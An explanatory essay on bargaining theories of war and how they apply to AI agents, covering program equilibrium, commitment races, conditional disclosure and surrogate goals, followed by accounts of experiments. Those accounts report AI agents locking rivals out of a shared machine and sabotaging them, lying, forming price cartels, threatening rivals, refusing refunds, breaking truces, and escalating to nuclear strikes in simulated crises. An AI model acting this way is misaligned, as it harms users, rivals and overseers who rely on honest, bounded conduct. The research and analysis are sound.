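The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which could not be divided between two candidates. In the example with p = 0.6, a side that gets nothing would rather fight, since war is worth 0.5 to the first side and 0.3 to the second. An indivisible prize therefore seems to make war rational even when both sides know everything and keep their word.

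Fearon accepts that a prize that can't be divided could lead to war, but doubts that this happens often. The side that gives up the prize can take money or a concession on another issue instead. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. The parties can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to share out construction contracts. Two kings could in theory have alternated on the Spanish throne, but no one at home would have accepted it. Fearon concludes that domestic politics is usually a bigger obstacle to compromise than the nature of the prize.

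Powell's objection is stronger, because it holds even if the prize is indivisible and the parties have nothing else to trade. They could hold a lottery that gives the first side the prize with probability 0.6, its chance of winning a war. Clifton suggests that they could draw the winner from a war simulator that both trust. The lottery is worth 0.6 to the first side and 0.4 to the second, so each does 0.1 better than by fighting. But if the first side loses the draw, it has nothing and can still get 0.5 by going to war. An indivisible prize therefore makes war rational only if the parties cannot bind themselves to accept the lottery's result, which is a commitment problem.

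Some disputes may still be hard to settle by lottery. Powell cites Hassner, who argues that people often see sacred places as indivisible and that this makes a settlement harder to reach. Such a belief helps explain why the parties never try a lottery or a payment, but it does not show that war serves them better.

### Clashing ideas of fairness

Two sides with a bargaining range must still agree on a point within it, and they may have different ideas of what is fair. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) lists this among the challenges for cooperation. Suppose again that the range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. The two sides will fight if the first insists on 0.6 because it thinks shares should reflect strength, and the second refuses to concede more than 0.5 because it believes in equal shares.

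If the two sides care only about how much of the prize they get, this clash explains why they fight, but fighting is still irrational. The second side would keep 0.4 by accepting its opponent's idea of fairness and can expect only 0.3 from war. But some people would rather accept a loss than agree to terms they think are unjust. If each side experiences getting less than its fair share as an extra loss of more than 0.1, no settlement leaves both sides better off than war would, and fighting is rational by their own standards.

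The main objection is that parties tend to prefer principles that benefit them. A side that claims to care deeply about fairness may just be holding out for more. Its opponent cannot tell the least it would accept, so the dispute becomes one about private information.

### False beliefs

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Suppose the first side believes that p is 0.8 and the second believes that it is 0.5. If each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself (a = b = 0.1), the first insists on at least 0.7 and the second will concede at most 0.6. More generally, no settlement is acceptable to both if the first side's estimate of p exceeds the second's by more than a + b.

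For Fearon, disagreement about who would win a war is a fully rational explanation for fighting only if it comes from private information, meaning that each party knows something the other does not. He relies on the economist John Harsanyi's argument that two fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate. If they disagree because of national pride, or because the question is too complicated for them, at least one has reasoned imperfectly. Fighting may be that party's best choice given what it believes, but a fully rational party would not have the belief.

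Leaders do not seem to correct false beliefs about an opponent's strength during bargaining, even though its refusal to back down should suggest that it may be stronger than it looked. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders became less confident of winning because the other side stood firm, although they often changed their minds about its willingness to fight. He took this as a sign that ordinary errors of judgement may cause more disagreement about strength than secret information does. Both may have contributed to the disagreement between Russia and Japan in 1904, when many Russians held the Japanese army in contempt.

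### A wish to harm

Fearon's puzzle also assumes that neither side enjoys fighting for its own sake, and he mentions the exception only in a clause. Hostility eliminates the bargaining range only if it is strong and mutual. In the example with p = 0.6, if the first side values each unit its opponent loses as much as each unit it gains, it will accept no less than 0.6, up from 0.5. A range from 0.6 to 0.7 remains because a larger share for the first side also leaves its opponent with less, so concessions can satisfy even a spiteful side. If both sides feel this way, they can settle only at 0.6, and with any more spite they cannot settle at all.

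If two sides want to hurt each other, war between them is rational and, by their own standards, wastes nothing. But this explanation is too easy to apply to any war, since anyone can claim afterward that the two sides had this motive. The claim therefore needs evidence other than the war itself. Hostile words are weak evidence, because a side that only wants a better settlement also has reason to sound hostile.

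### How well the model fits real wars

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that if uncertainty causes war, no one can predict individual wars. In the example with weak and strong opponents, the first side has the same information and makes the same demand in either case, and whether war follows depends on something it cannot see. If it could see this, it would change its demand. A researcher who knows no more than the participants can therefore identify dangerous crises, but can predict which will end in war little better than by tossing a coin. This limits what the theory can predict but does not show that it is wrong. Fearon accepts a related criticism, that secrets and the lack of a world government are always present and so cannot explain why one dispute leads to war and another does not, but he replies that the models show which variables matter, such as the size of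 a shift in power or the cost of fighting.

Powell objects that private information explains some wars badly. Fighting reveals strength, so after a few years both sides should know roughly what to expect and settle. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. The approach of the Second World War is also hard to explain this way. When private information is the only problem, a side that learns exactly what would satisfy its opponent should always prefer to concede it. But after Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, British leaders became more certain of what he wanted and less willing to concede it.

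Powell grants that Hitler's uncertainty about whether Britain would fight may explain why the war began when it did. Hitler postponed his attack on Poland in August 1939 after learning that Britain had ratified its treaty with the Poles and that Italy was not ready, and on the eve of the invasion he still expected Britain not to fight. But this uncertainty does not explain his attack on Britain in the summer of 1940, because by then he knew that Britain would not give in.

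Commitment problems explain the start of such wars better than their end. Gartzke asks why a side that fights because it cannot trust its rival's future promises would ever trust the promises in a peace treaty. By this logic, such wars would continue until one side can no longer fight, and governments that foresee this have a strong reason to avoid them. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) also find the existing versions of the theory incomplete. The two-year example avoids the difficulty only by assuming that the winner takes everything.

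The basic model also treats each side as a single decision-maker, although the leaders who choose war often do not bear its losses. That alone does not rule out a settlement. With p = 0.6, a leader who bears none of the losses would still settle for 0.6, and the opponent would concede up to 0.7 to avoid its own losses. But the range of acceptable settlements can disappear if victory also brings the leader a private reward. Suppose winning would keep him in office, which he values at 0.2. He then expects 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 from war, more than the opponent will concede. Powell reaches a similar result in a model of two domestic factions, where the faction in power starts a war that harms the country as a whole only if fighting improves its chances of staying in power.

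## What changes when the bargainers are machines

Fighting wastes value, so both sides could usually do better by settling. People who are less worried about conflict between machines commonly argue that sufficiently intelligent machines would therefore always settle. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) examines whether this is true of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

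### From intelligence to peace

Finding a deal is often easier than making it binding. In the earlier two-year example, the rising and declining sides both know that a promise of 0.4 of next year's prize, if kept, would leave each better off than war. They fight because nothing makes the promise binding, and greater intelligence would not change that.

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an article in the 2022 series, argues that it matters whether the parties can make commitments that others can rely on and disclose private information in a form that others can verify. If the parties already know everything relevant about each other, being able to condition their commitments on each other's commitments and use a shared lottery is enough to make an efficient settlement an equilibrium.

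Machines might acquire both abilities. An AGI could let its counterpart inspect a copy of it to learn which commitments it had made. Two AGIs could also build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. In the two-year example, the rising side could hand its forces to such a successor this year, before it grows stronger, and its promise would hold. Machines that can bind themselves could also settle disputes over indivisible prizes by lottery, because the loser could not go to war over the result.

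But an AGI might be able to start a destructive conflict before anyone, including the AGI itself, can inspect a rival system or design a trustworthy successor. Even an AGI that could build a more transparent successor might delay if the work took so long that a rival pulled ahead. Some systems may also be too complex to disclose. If a system's willingness to fight depends on a vast number of details, others may be able to learn it only by running simulations of its behavior that require a lot of computation.

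Partial progress could make things worse. Clifton warns that an agent whose commitments are more credible may make threats more often, which may increase the total losses from conflict. Outsiders cannot easily assess his evidence, which is internal modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

### How copying, speed and training affect the causes of conflict

Copying and speed can make commitment problems worse. An army takes years to build, but a developer that obtains more computing power can quickly run more copies of its agents. Power could then shift faster than it did in Europe before 1914, and a large, rapid shift gives the declining side a reason to attack. The advantage of striking first would also grow if a cyberattack could disable the other side before it responded.

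Shared training may reduce disagreement about who would win a fight, since systems with the same training and evidence should reach similar estimates. Systems from different developers may still reach different ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that the evidence about another agent can fit many models of it, especially if the agent has reason to hide what it knows. It suggests that before bargaining, agents agree on an explicit model of their situation, including how likely each of them is to have various secrets.

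Separately trained agents may also aim for different deals. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes experiments by Stastny and colleagues with a learning algorithm called LOLA. Agents from separate training runs generally cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but they often failed to cooperate in a game about two people who want to attend a concert together, where one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. The prisoner's dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome, while the concert game has two and each player prefers a different one. Developers who each train a cooperative agent may therefore still produce agents that cannot agree with each other.

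Training could even make AI systems spiteful. If developers keep the agents that score best relative to their opponents, an agent can gain by lowering an opponent's score, even if this also lowers its own somewhat. Clifton compares this to the evolutionary pressures that may have favoured spite in animals and people. He thinks it unlikely that an AGI would be so spiteful that no settlement could satisfy it, but milder spite would still make the other causes of conflict more dangerous.

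### Programs that read each other's source code

Software differs from people in that one party can, at least in principle, read exactly how the other will decide. In the arms race described earlier, each government gets −1 if both disarm, −2 if both arm, 0 if it arms alone and −3 if it disarms alone. Suppose that each government submits a computer program to decide for it, and that each program can read the other's source code. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers a program with this rule:

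- If the other program is identical to this one, disarm. Otherwise, arm.

If both governments submit this program, both disarm and get −1. If one submits anything else, the other's program arms, so the government that switched gets at most −2. Neither can gain by switching, so mutual disarmament is an equilibrium even though they play only once. An ordinary promise to disarm fails because a government can break it, whereas here the program that the other side reads is the one that acts.

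Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. A player's threat point is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself when all the others try to minimize that payoff. In the arms race, it is −2 for each player. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any combination of strategies that gives every player at least its threat point.

The result also covers very unequal deals. Suppose the first government disarms with probability 0.6 and the second always disarms. The first gets −0.6 on average and the second gets −1.8. The second accepts this because any other program would make the first arm, leaving the second with −2. Mutual arming also remains an equilibrium. Readable code therefore makes good deals possible but does not determine which deal the parties will reach.

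The identical-copy rule is also fragile. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that a single extra space in one program would make both arm. So would writing the same rule in a different order. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds run by AI systems. Each fund would prefer that both donate to fight global warming, but is tempted to spend its money cleaning up its own town. Their programs may have to differ, because each needs code for its own causes.

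Less exact comparisons are easy to abuse. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs checked whether their opponent's code contained particular words. He believes the winning program contained such words but defected anyway.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison with a search for a mathematical proof. Its program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its rules of proof are reliable, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The other program can use different spacing or even a different programming language, because the proof concerns what that program does.

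It may seem that two FairBots would get stuck, since each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that they do not. The theorem concerns any statement P and any system of proof that is powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic. If the system can prove that "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. For the two FairBots, the argument runs:

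1. Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If P is provable, each FairBot can prove that the other cooperates, so each cooperates, and P is true.
3. Step 2 follows from the text of the two programs, so the system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

Real programs cannot search through infinitely many proofs, but in 2019 Andrew Critch showed that the argument still works if each program checks all proofs up to a sufficient length. The result depends on what the programs try to prove. By the same logic, two programs would defect against each other if each defects whenever it can prove the other will defect, and otherwise cooperates.

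FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although FairBot's owner would gain more if it defected. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but defects against unconditional cooperators.

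For modern AI systems, the main difficulty is finding the proofs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

A program could instead run its opponent and copy whatever it does. But if both programs do this, they simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this problem by adding chance. His program cooperates with a small probability, such as 1 per cent, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs play each other, they produce a chain of nested simulations, which ends once one of them cooperates without running the other. Every program further up the chain copies that choice, so both players cooperate. In the arms race, a government whose program always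 arms would get −1.98 on average against this program, instead of the −1 it would get by cooperating. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

At 1 per cent, the chain averages about a hundred links, and for a large AI model each link would mean running the whole model again. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also mentions long running times as a weakness. The 2018 program also does not generally work with three or more players. Cooper and colleagues extend the method and prove a general result similar to Tennenholtz's for programs that can all see the same random numbers. They also show that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot achieve everything that the identical-copy rule can.

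Agents might be able to cooperate without reading each other's code. *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium* finds that agents who see only a single number measuring how much their programs differ can sustain roughly the same cooperative outcomes as agents with full access to each other's code. This approach could suit systems that share much of their training.

Two near-copies may have a reason to cooperate without any such measurement, because each can expect the other to choose as it does. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. An agent following evidential decision theory picks the action with the best expected outcome, counting its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. If the other agent makes the same choice with probability m, disarming has an expected payoff of 2m − 3 and arming one of −2m, so disarming is better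 when m is above 0.75. An agent following causal decision theory arms however similar the two are, because its choice does not cause the other's. Similarity does not guarantee cooperation in practice either, since the copies in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma all defected at the same moment.

Tennenholtz's theorem requires that each side can read the program that will act for the other, that the program runs as written, and that nobody changes it afterwards. Today's AI agents do not meet these conditions. Most leading developers keep their models' parameters secret, and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that revealing source code or strategies may be impractical. Even if developers published everything, an agent's behaviour would still depend on instructions that its principal can change at any time. Simple trading programs come closer, but as Oesterheld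 tells Filan, their owners have good reason to keep competitors from learning how they work.

### Commitment races

The ability to make binding commitments also creates a new danger, because a party can commit to an aggressive demand as easily as to a fair deal. In chicken, a driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, so both drivers want to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes how agents that choose entirely by expected consequences give way to an opponent that has already committed, even if it did so only to exploit them. This rewards whoever commits first.

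A small addition to the game shows how this can harm both drivers. Suppose that before the game, each driver decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to throw out their steering wheel. If only one does, the other notices and swerves. If neither does, they play as before, which is worth −0.1 to each on average. A driver who is sure that the other will keep the wheel should throw out their own, since 1 is better than −0.1. But if both throw out their wheels, they crash.

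In the equilibrium where both drivers use the same strategy, each throws out the wheel about 11 per cent of the time. They crash in about two of every hundred meetings, compared with one when the wheels can't be removed, and the average payoff falls from −0.1 to about −0.2. Each driver acts rationally, yet both would be better off if neither had the option.

The same thing can happen in bargaining. Suppose both sides would rather settle than fight as long as the first side's share is between 0.5 and 0.7. If the first side binds itself to accept no less than 0.65 and the second binds itself to concede no more than 0.55, they will fight. Clifton stresses that more credible commitments do not solve this problem, because each side may have to commit before it knows what the other has committed to. Agents that can bind themselves within milliseconds make the problem harder, because they leave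 one another little time to check.

Transparency can help or harm. Clifton notes in his 2020 research agenda that a country that watches its rival closely may discover a doomsday device while its rival is still building it. But in a game of chicken, a driver has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen.

Some proposals aim to limit the damage when commitments clash. Clifton suggests that agents could attach a fallback to their commitments, so that if two demands are incompatible, the agents try another way of bargaining, with further fallbacks if that fails too. This could prevent many disasters, but the agents need compatible fallbacks, and an agent that expects a fallback to prevent disaster may make a more aggressive demand. Agents could also have a waiting period before commitments become binding, so that they can withdraw incompatible ones, though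 this may only postpone the race to make commitments until the end of the waiting period.

A bolder reply is that superintelligent systems would solve the problem themselves. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an agent can escape the race by not simulating its opponent until it has made its own commitment. Its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw. The revised proposal aims only to stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

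The calculation for chicken shows that rational agents can end up worse off when they are able to commit, but there is no general proof that advanced AI systems would end up in races to commit first. Current AI agents can hardly bind themselves, because their developers and users can change their instructions or switch them off. The people in charge could still create a race by giving automated systems rigid orders.

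### Revealing secrets on conditions

In the earlier example of private information, the first side demanded 0.8 of the prize and a strong opponent fought. If the opponent could prove its strength, the first side would demand only 0.5 and the two sides would not fight.

The ability to prove strength can also lead almost everyone to disclose theirs, a process economists call unravelling. The strongest parties disclose first because they have the most to gain. Anyone who stays silent is then known not to be among the strongest, so the next strongest want to disclose too, and so on.

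Proving one's strength can fail to prevent a fight if the proof reveals something the other side can exploit. Suppose a strong opponent can prove its strength only by revealing how a secret weapon works, and that this would raise the first side's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6. The first side could then demand up to 0.7 and leave the opponent with 0.3. The opponent would rather keep the secret and fight, which is worth 0.5 to it.

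DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional. Before it learns anything, the first side binds itself to settle for 0.45 if the opponent proves that it is strong, and to make no other use of what it learns. Without that proof, the first side demands 0.8 as before. A strong opponent now gets 0.55 instead of 0.5, and the first side gets 0.45 from it instead of 0.3. A weak opponent gets 0.2 either way.

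Clifton suggests that machines could bargain without revealing a weapon's secret to the other side. They would make copies of themselves, which would inspect each other and send back only the information needed to reach an agreement.

Clifton says he and DiGiovanni proved in 2022 that agents capable of conditional disclosure and commitment always have an efficient equilibrium available. The agents could still fail to coordinate on it. They must also be able to verify that a disclosure is true and complete, but nobody today can reliably read a large model's aims from its parameters, let alone prove them to a rival. Much of the relevant information would also lie outside the machine. For example, a government's agent could publish all its code without revealing how many missiles the government has.

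### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Even if the parties cannot always avoid conflict, they may be able to make it less destructive. Oesterheld and Tobias Baumann developed the idea of a surrogate goal, something an agent treats as if it mattered so that others will threaten it instead of what the agent's principal values. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a harmless button that the agent does not want anyone to press.

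Suppose someone threatens to destroy something worth 10 to the principal unless the principal's agent hands over 4. If the agent gives in 80 per cent of the time and the threatener otherwise carries out the threat, the principal loses 5.2 on average. Now suppose the principal makes the agent treat someone pressing a harmless button exactly as it would treat a loss of 10. The threatener threatens to press the button instead, and the agent still gives in 80 per cent of the time. When the agent refuses, the threatener presses the button and nothing is destroyed. The principal's average loss falls to 3.2, and the threatener collects as much as before.

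This works only if the threatener believes that the agent really cares about the button. The principal has reason to want an agent that only pretends to care and ignores threats involving the button. A threatener who suspected this would go back to the original threat, so the agent's motives have to be visible to the threatener.

Surrogate goals may also encourage threats if pressing the button is easier for the threatener than destroying something. If the threatener went from making threats in half of all encounters to making them in every one, the principal's average loss per encounter would rise from 2.6 to 3.2. Pressing the button should therefore be almost as hard for the threatener as carrying out the original threat.

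Oesterheld and Conitzer generalised the idea into safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to a game that are certain to produce a Pareto improvement if the agents play as they would have anyway. The agents therefore do not need to agree on how likely conflict is.

In chicken, for example, the drivers' principals could install a device that reduces the loss from a crash from 10 to 2, and instruct their agents to keep treating a crash as a loss of 10. The agents would still crash in one meeting out of a hundred, but the average loss would fall from 0.1 to 0.02. Agents that took the device into account would drive on half the time and crash in a quarter of all meetings, raising the average loss to 0.5. The device is a safe improvement only because the agents ignore it when they decide how to drive.

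The guarantee holds only if the agents keep playing as they did before and are transparent enough for each side to check this. Neither condition is assured in current systems. The parties may also disagree about which of several such improvements to adopt, and would then have to bargain over that too.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, where much of this work began, worries in its *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that AI systems or their developers could make choices that rule out such improvements later. It proposes to test how current models reason about these improvements, but it expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining problems and is unsure how well the results will apply to future systems.

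### When a helpful AI makes things worse

Disclosure prevented war in the earlier example, but in other games the mere ability to disclose can provoke an attack. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a defender who is equally likely to be strong or weak and an attacker who does not know which. The table lists the defender's payoff first.

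| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Major attack** | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| **Minor attack** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **No attack** | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without further information, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor attack and 1 from no attack. It therefore launches a minor attack, and the defender gets 2.

Now suppose that an AI system knows how strong the defender is, can prove it publicly and acts only in the defender's interest. If the defender is strong, the AI reveals this, the attacker stays away, and the defender gets 3. If the defender is weak, the AI stays silent. But unravelling happens again, because the attacker now takes silence to mean that the defender is weak. It launches a major attack, which is the worst outcome for the defender, who gets −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5.

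An AI can also harm the defender by advising it privately. In another game by Mattsson and colleagues, the defender can guess a hidden fact or decline to guess. A wrong guess would greatly reduce the defender's payoff, so without advice the defender declines, the attacker chooses the milder of its two options, and the defender gets a payoff of 3. If an AI can reveal the fact to the defender, the attacker expects a correct guess and switches to the harsher option. The defender then gets 2 by following the advice and would get only 1 by ignoring it.

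In both games, the defender would be better off if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing. Even an intelligent, well-intentioned AI cannot do so credibly, because once it knows the facts, speaking is the best way to help.

Mattsson and colleagues prove that such games exist, but not that they are common. The attacker must also know that the AI is present and correctly predict its behavior. Current assistants cannot prove most of what they tell people, so the public version of the game does not yet describe them well. The private version requires less, since an attacker only has to expect that its target will receive good advice.

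### Can the problem wait for smarter systems?

Even if none of these methods works today, aligned AI systems might be much better than people at developing them. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that superintelligent agents will often find ways to cooperate, because cooperation is useful for almost any goal. People with superhuman assistants would also be better able to solve the remaining problems.

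It gives several reasons not to rely on this. Developers may fail to align the early systems and then have no trustworthy assistants to ask. AI capabilities may grow so quickly that people have to design powerful systems without much help from weaker ones. Competition may also leave even capable systems little time to work out how to cooperate.

Even aligned early systems will have to bargain with one another, including over the design of their successors. Clifton therefore suggests that the people overseeing these systems could learn which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage and which to discourage, so that no system locks in a catastrophic commitment before anyone has thought it through. This is a more modest aim than solving bargaining in advance.

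## What machines have done when their goals collided

Bargaining theory explains how capable and loyal agents could end up fighting. To find out whether today's agents do, researchers give them conflicting goals and watch what happens. Agents turned on each other in all the main experiments. How far they went, and whether they stopped, depended on the model, its training and what the researchers had told it.

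### Three orders for one program

In one experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same Python program, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. Each copy had its own machine, and the program ran on a fourth machine that all three could control. The copies started with no information about one another, and Anthropic didn't give them roles to play or tell them to compete. It ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model it tested.

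With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out of the shared machine, kept shutting down each other's software and disguised their own. Each was carrying out an order that happened to clash with the others' orders, and none had started out hostile. In many of the episodes that ended well, the agents realized this, removed their sabotage, left written apologies in the project and asked a person to decide.

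Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. In some, one agent won by force, usually by taking away the others' access. In others, all but one agent gave up, or all three accepted a truce. The rest were still unsettled after four hours. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or stayed unsettled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models were settled within two hours.

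The 98 per cent figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because it describes only how episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out and later let them back in, which Anthropic counted as a truce. Agents that have been locked out once may also negotiate differently, since they know it could happen again. Anthropic concludes that the ability to make peace does not simply improve with other abilities, and that more capable models can use force sooner. The second conclusion seems better supported than the first, since Mythos 5 almost always made peace in the end and the older models usually did not.

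A truce between agents can still fail their users. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* points out that in the performance contests mentioned earlier, two of the three users lost what they had asked for because of a deal they had no part in. At least two users were bound to be disappointed, because the shared program could end up in only one language, but the agents that stopped and asked a person left the choice of language to people. The article recommends rules that agents cannot negotiate away. For example, agents without administrator rights could not have locked each other out, and a coordinator that chose one language at the start would have prevented the dispute.

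The contests resemble Powell's lottery for prizes that cannot be divided. The losing agents kept the bargain, although nothing bound them to accept the result. Perhaps copies of one model easily agree on what counts as a fair test, or perhaps they gave their orders less weight than governments give territory. Anthropic tested only its own models, and agents from different developers might not behave the same way.

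The experiment cannot show how often such conflicts begin, because the researchers created the clash and gave the agents the power to lock each other out. Anthropic says it took the idea from behaviour it had seen in actual use, but does not describe any cases.

### Rival vending machines

Competing businesses can all make a profit, unlike the programming agents, whose orders could not all be carried out. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, studies this kind of competition with Vending-Bench. In the basic version, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

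According to Anderson, Claude models in the Arena lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic traced this behaviour to training in business skills and in withstanding hostile agents. It left out both kinds of training for Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, and Anderson reports that the behaviour disappeared.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model no longer practised deception but still joined price cartels, though less often than its predecessors. It also earned less than Opus 4.7 and fell for more scams. Some of the lost income may have been unrelated to honesty, since Opus 4.8 earned much more when Andon Labs set it to reason less, though still not as much as Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning fills up the model's working memory, so it has to condense its notes more often and forgets things.

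The result suggests that training an agent to resist exploitation may also teach it to exploit others. Anderson adds that such training could make agents hold on to their current goals and so become harder to correct. But Opus 4.8 also differed from Opus 4.7 in other ways, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. Success also does not seem to require dishonesty. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 in the Arena without inventing quotes from suppliers or withholding refunds, although it did join price cartels.

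The improvement did not last in later models. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models, and found that it gave justifications for its misconduct. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers, broke truces and ignored refunds.

Opus 5 also took part in an Arena round in July against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechFeed reports that each agent knew its rivals were AI systems but not which models they were. All three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch account quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller.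 This was a prisoner's dilemma in which one player broke its promise. Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, but one round is not enough to tell whether Sol came first because it broke the agreement.

General safety tests may be a poor guide to how an agent treats its competitors. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it said the model's rate of misaligned behaviour was similar to that of Mythos Preview, its best-aligned model at the time. But in its business simulation, Andon Labs had found deception by Mythos Preview and none by Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. This is compatible with the misconduct in the Arena, which was not new, but a business that relied on the summary could easily miss that misconduct.

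### Leaders in a nuclear crisis

Researchers have also cast language models as national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, a 2024 paper by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. The models included early versions of ChatGPT and Claude. They sometimes used nuclear weapons, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*.

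In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play each other, two at a time, as leaders of fictional nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then chose what it actually did. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Once a side reached the nuclear options, an accident could push its move up by as many as three steps, and only that side knew it was an accident.

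Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets, in 95 per cent of the games, and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses 95 per cent in its headline instead for the share of games in which both sides made nuclear threats. The figure for tactical use may be somewhat too high because it covers every move from a tactical strike upwards, including two kinds of threat against cities, which a side could make without firing anything.

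The three models played very differently. The table leaves games against a copy out of the wins but counts them in the other rows.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Moves that matched the announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Games at or above tactical use | 86% | 64% | 79% |
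| Games with all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but went further than announced once the crisis became nuclear. Gemini was unpredictable throughout and was the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because an accident escalated a move that was extreme but short of all-out war.

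Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play most. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game, it held back for 18 turns and then chose a series of nuclear strikes on the nineteenth. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack, reasoning that GPT-5.2 rarely carried out its threats. GPT-5.2's change from 0 wins in 4 games to 6 in 8 could still be luck, since chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 6 per cent of the time. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the change in its use of nuclear weapons.

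Game theory gives one reason to expect such a change. Restraint can be worthwhile while the other side still has time to reward it, but on the last turn no time is left. But the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories from those without. In one, the players learned that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. In another, defeat meant the end of their government. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories.

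### Why no one backed down

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose one. The most conciliatory move any model made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of moves. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

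The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. Each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead won the game. One side's gain was always the other's loss. The fighting wore down both sides' forces, but dead civilians and ruined cities did not affect the score. Leaving out those losses left almost no bargaining range, so a concession was a bad move for a player who cared only about winning.

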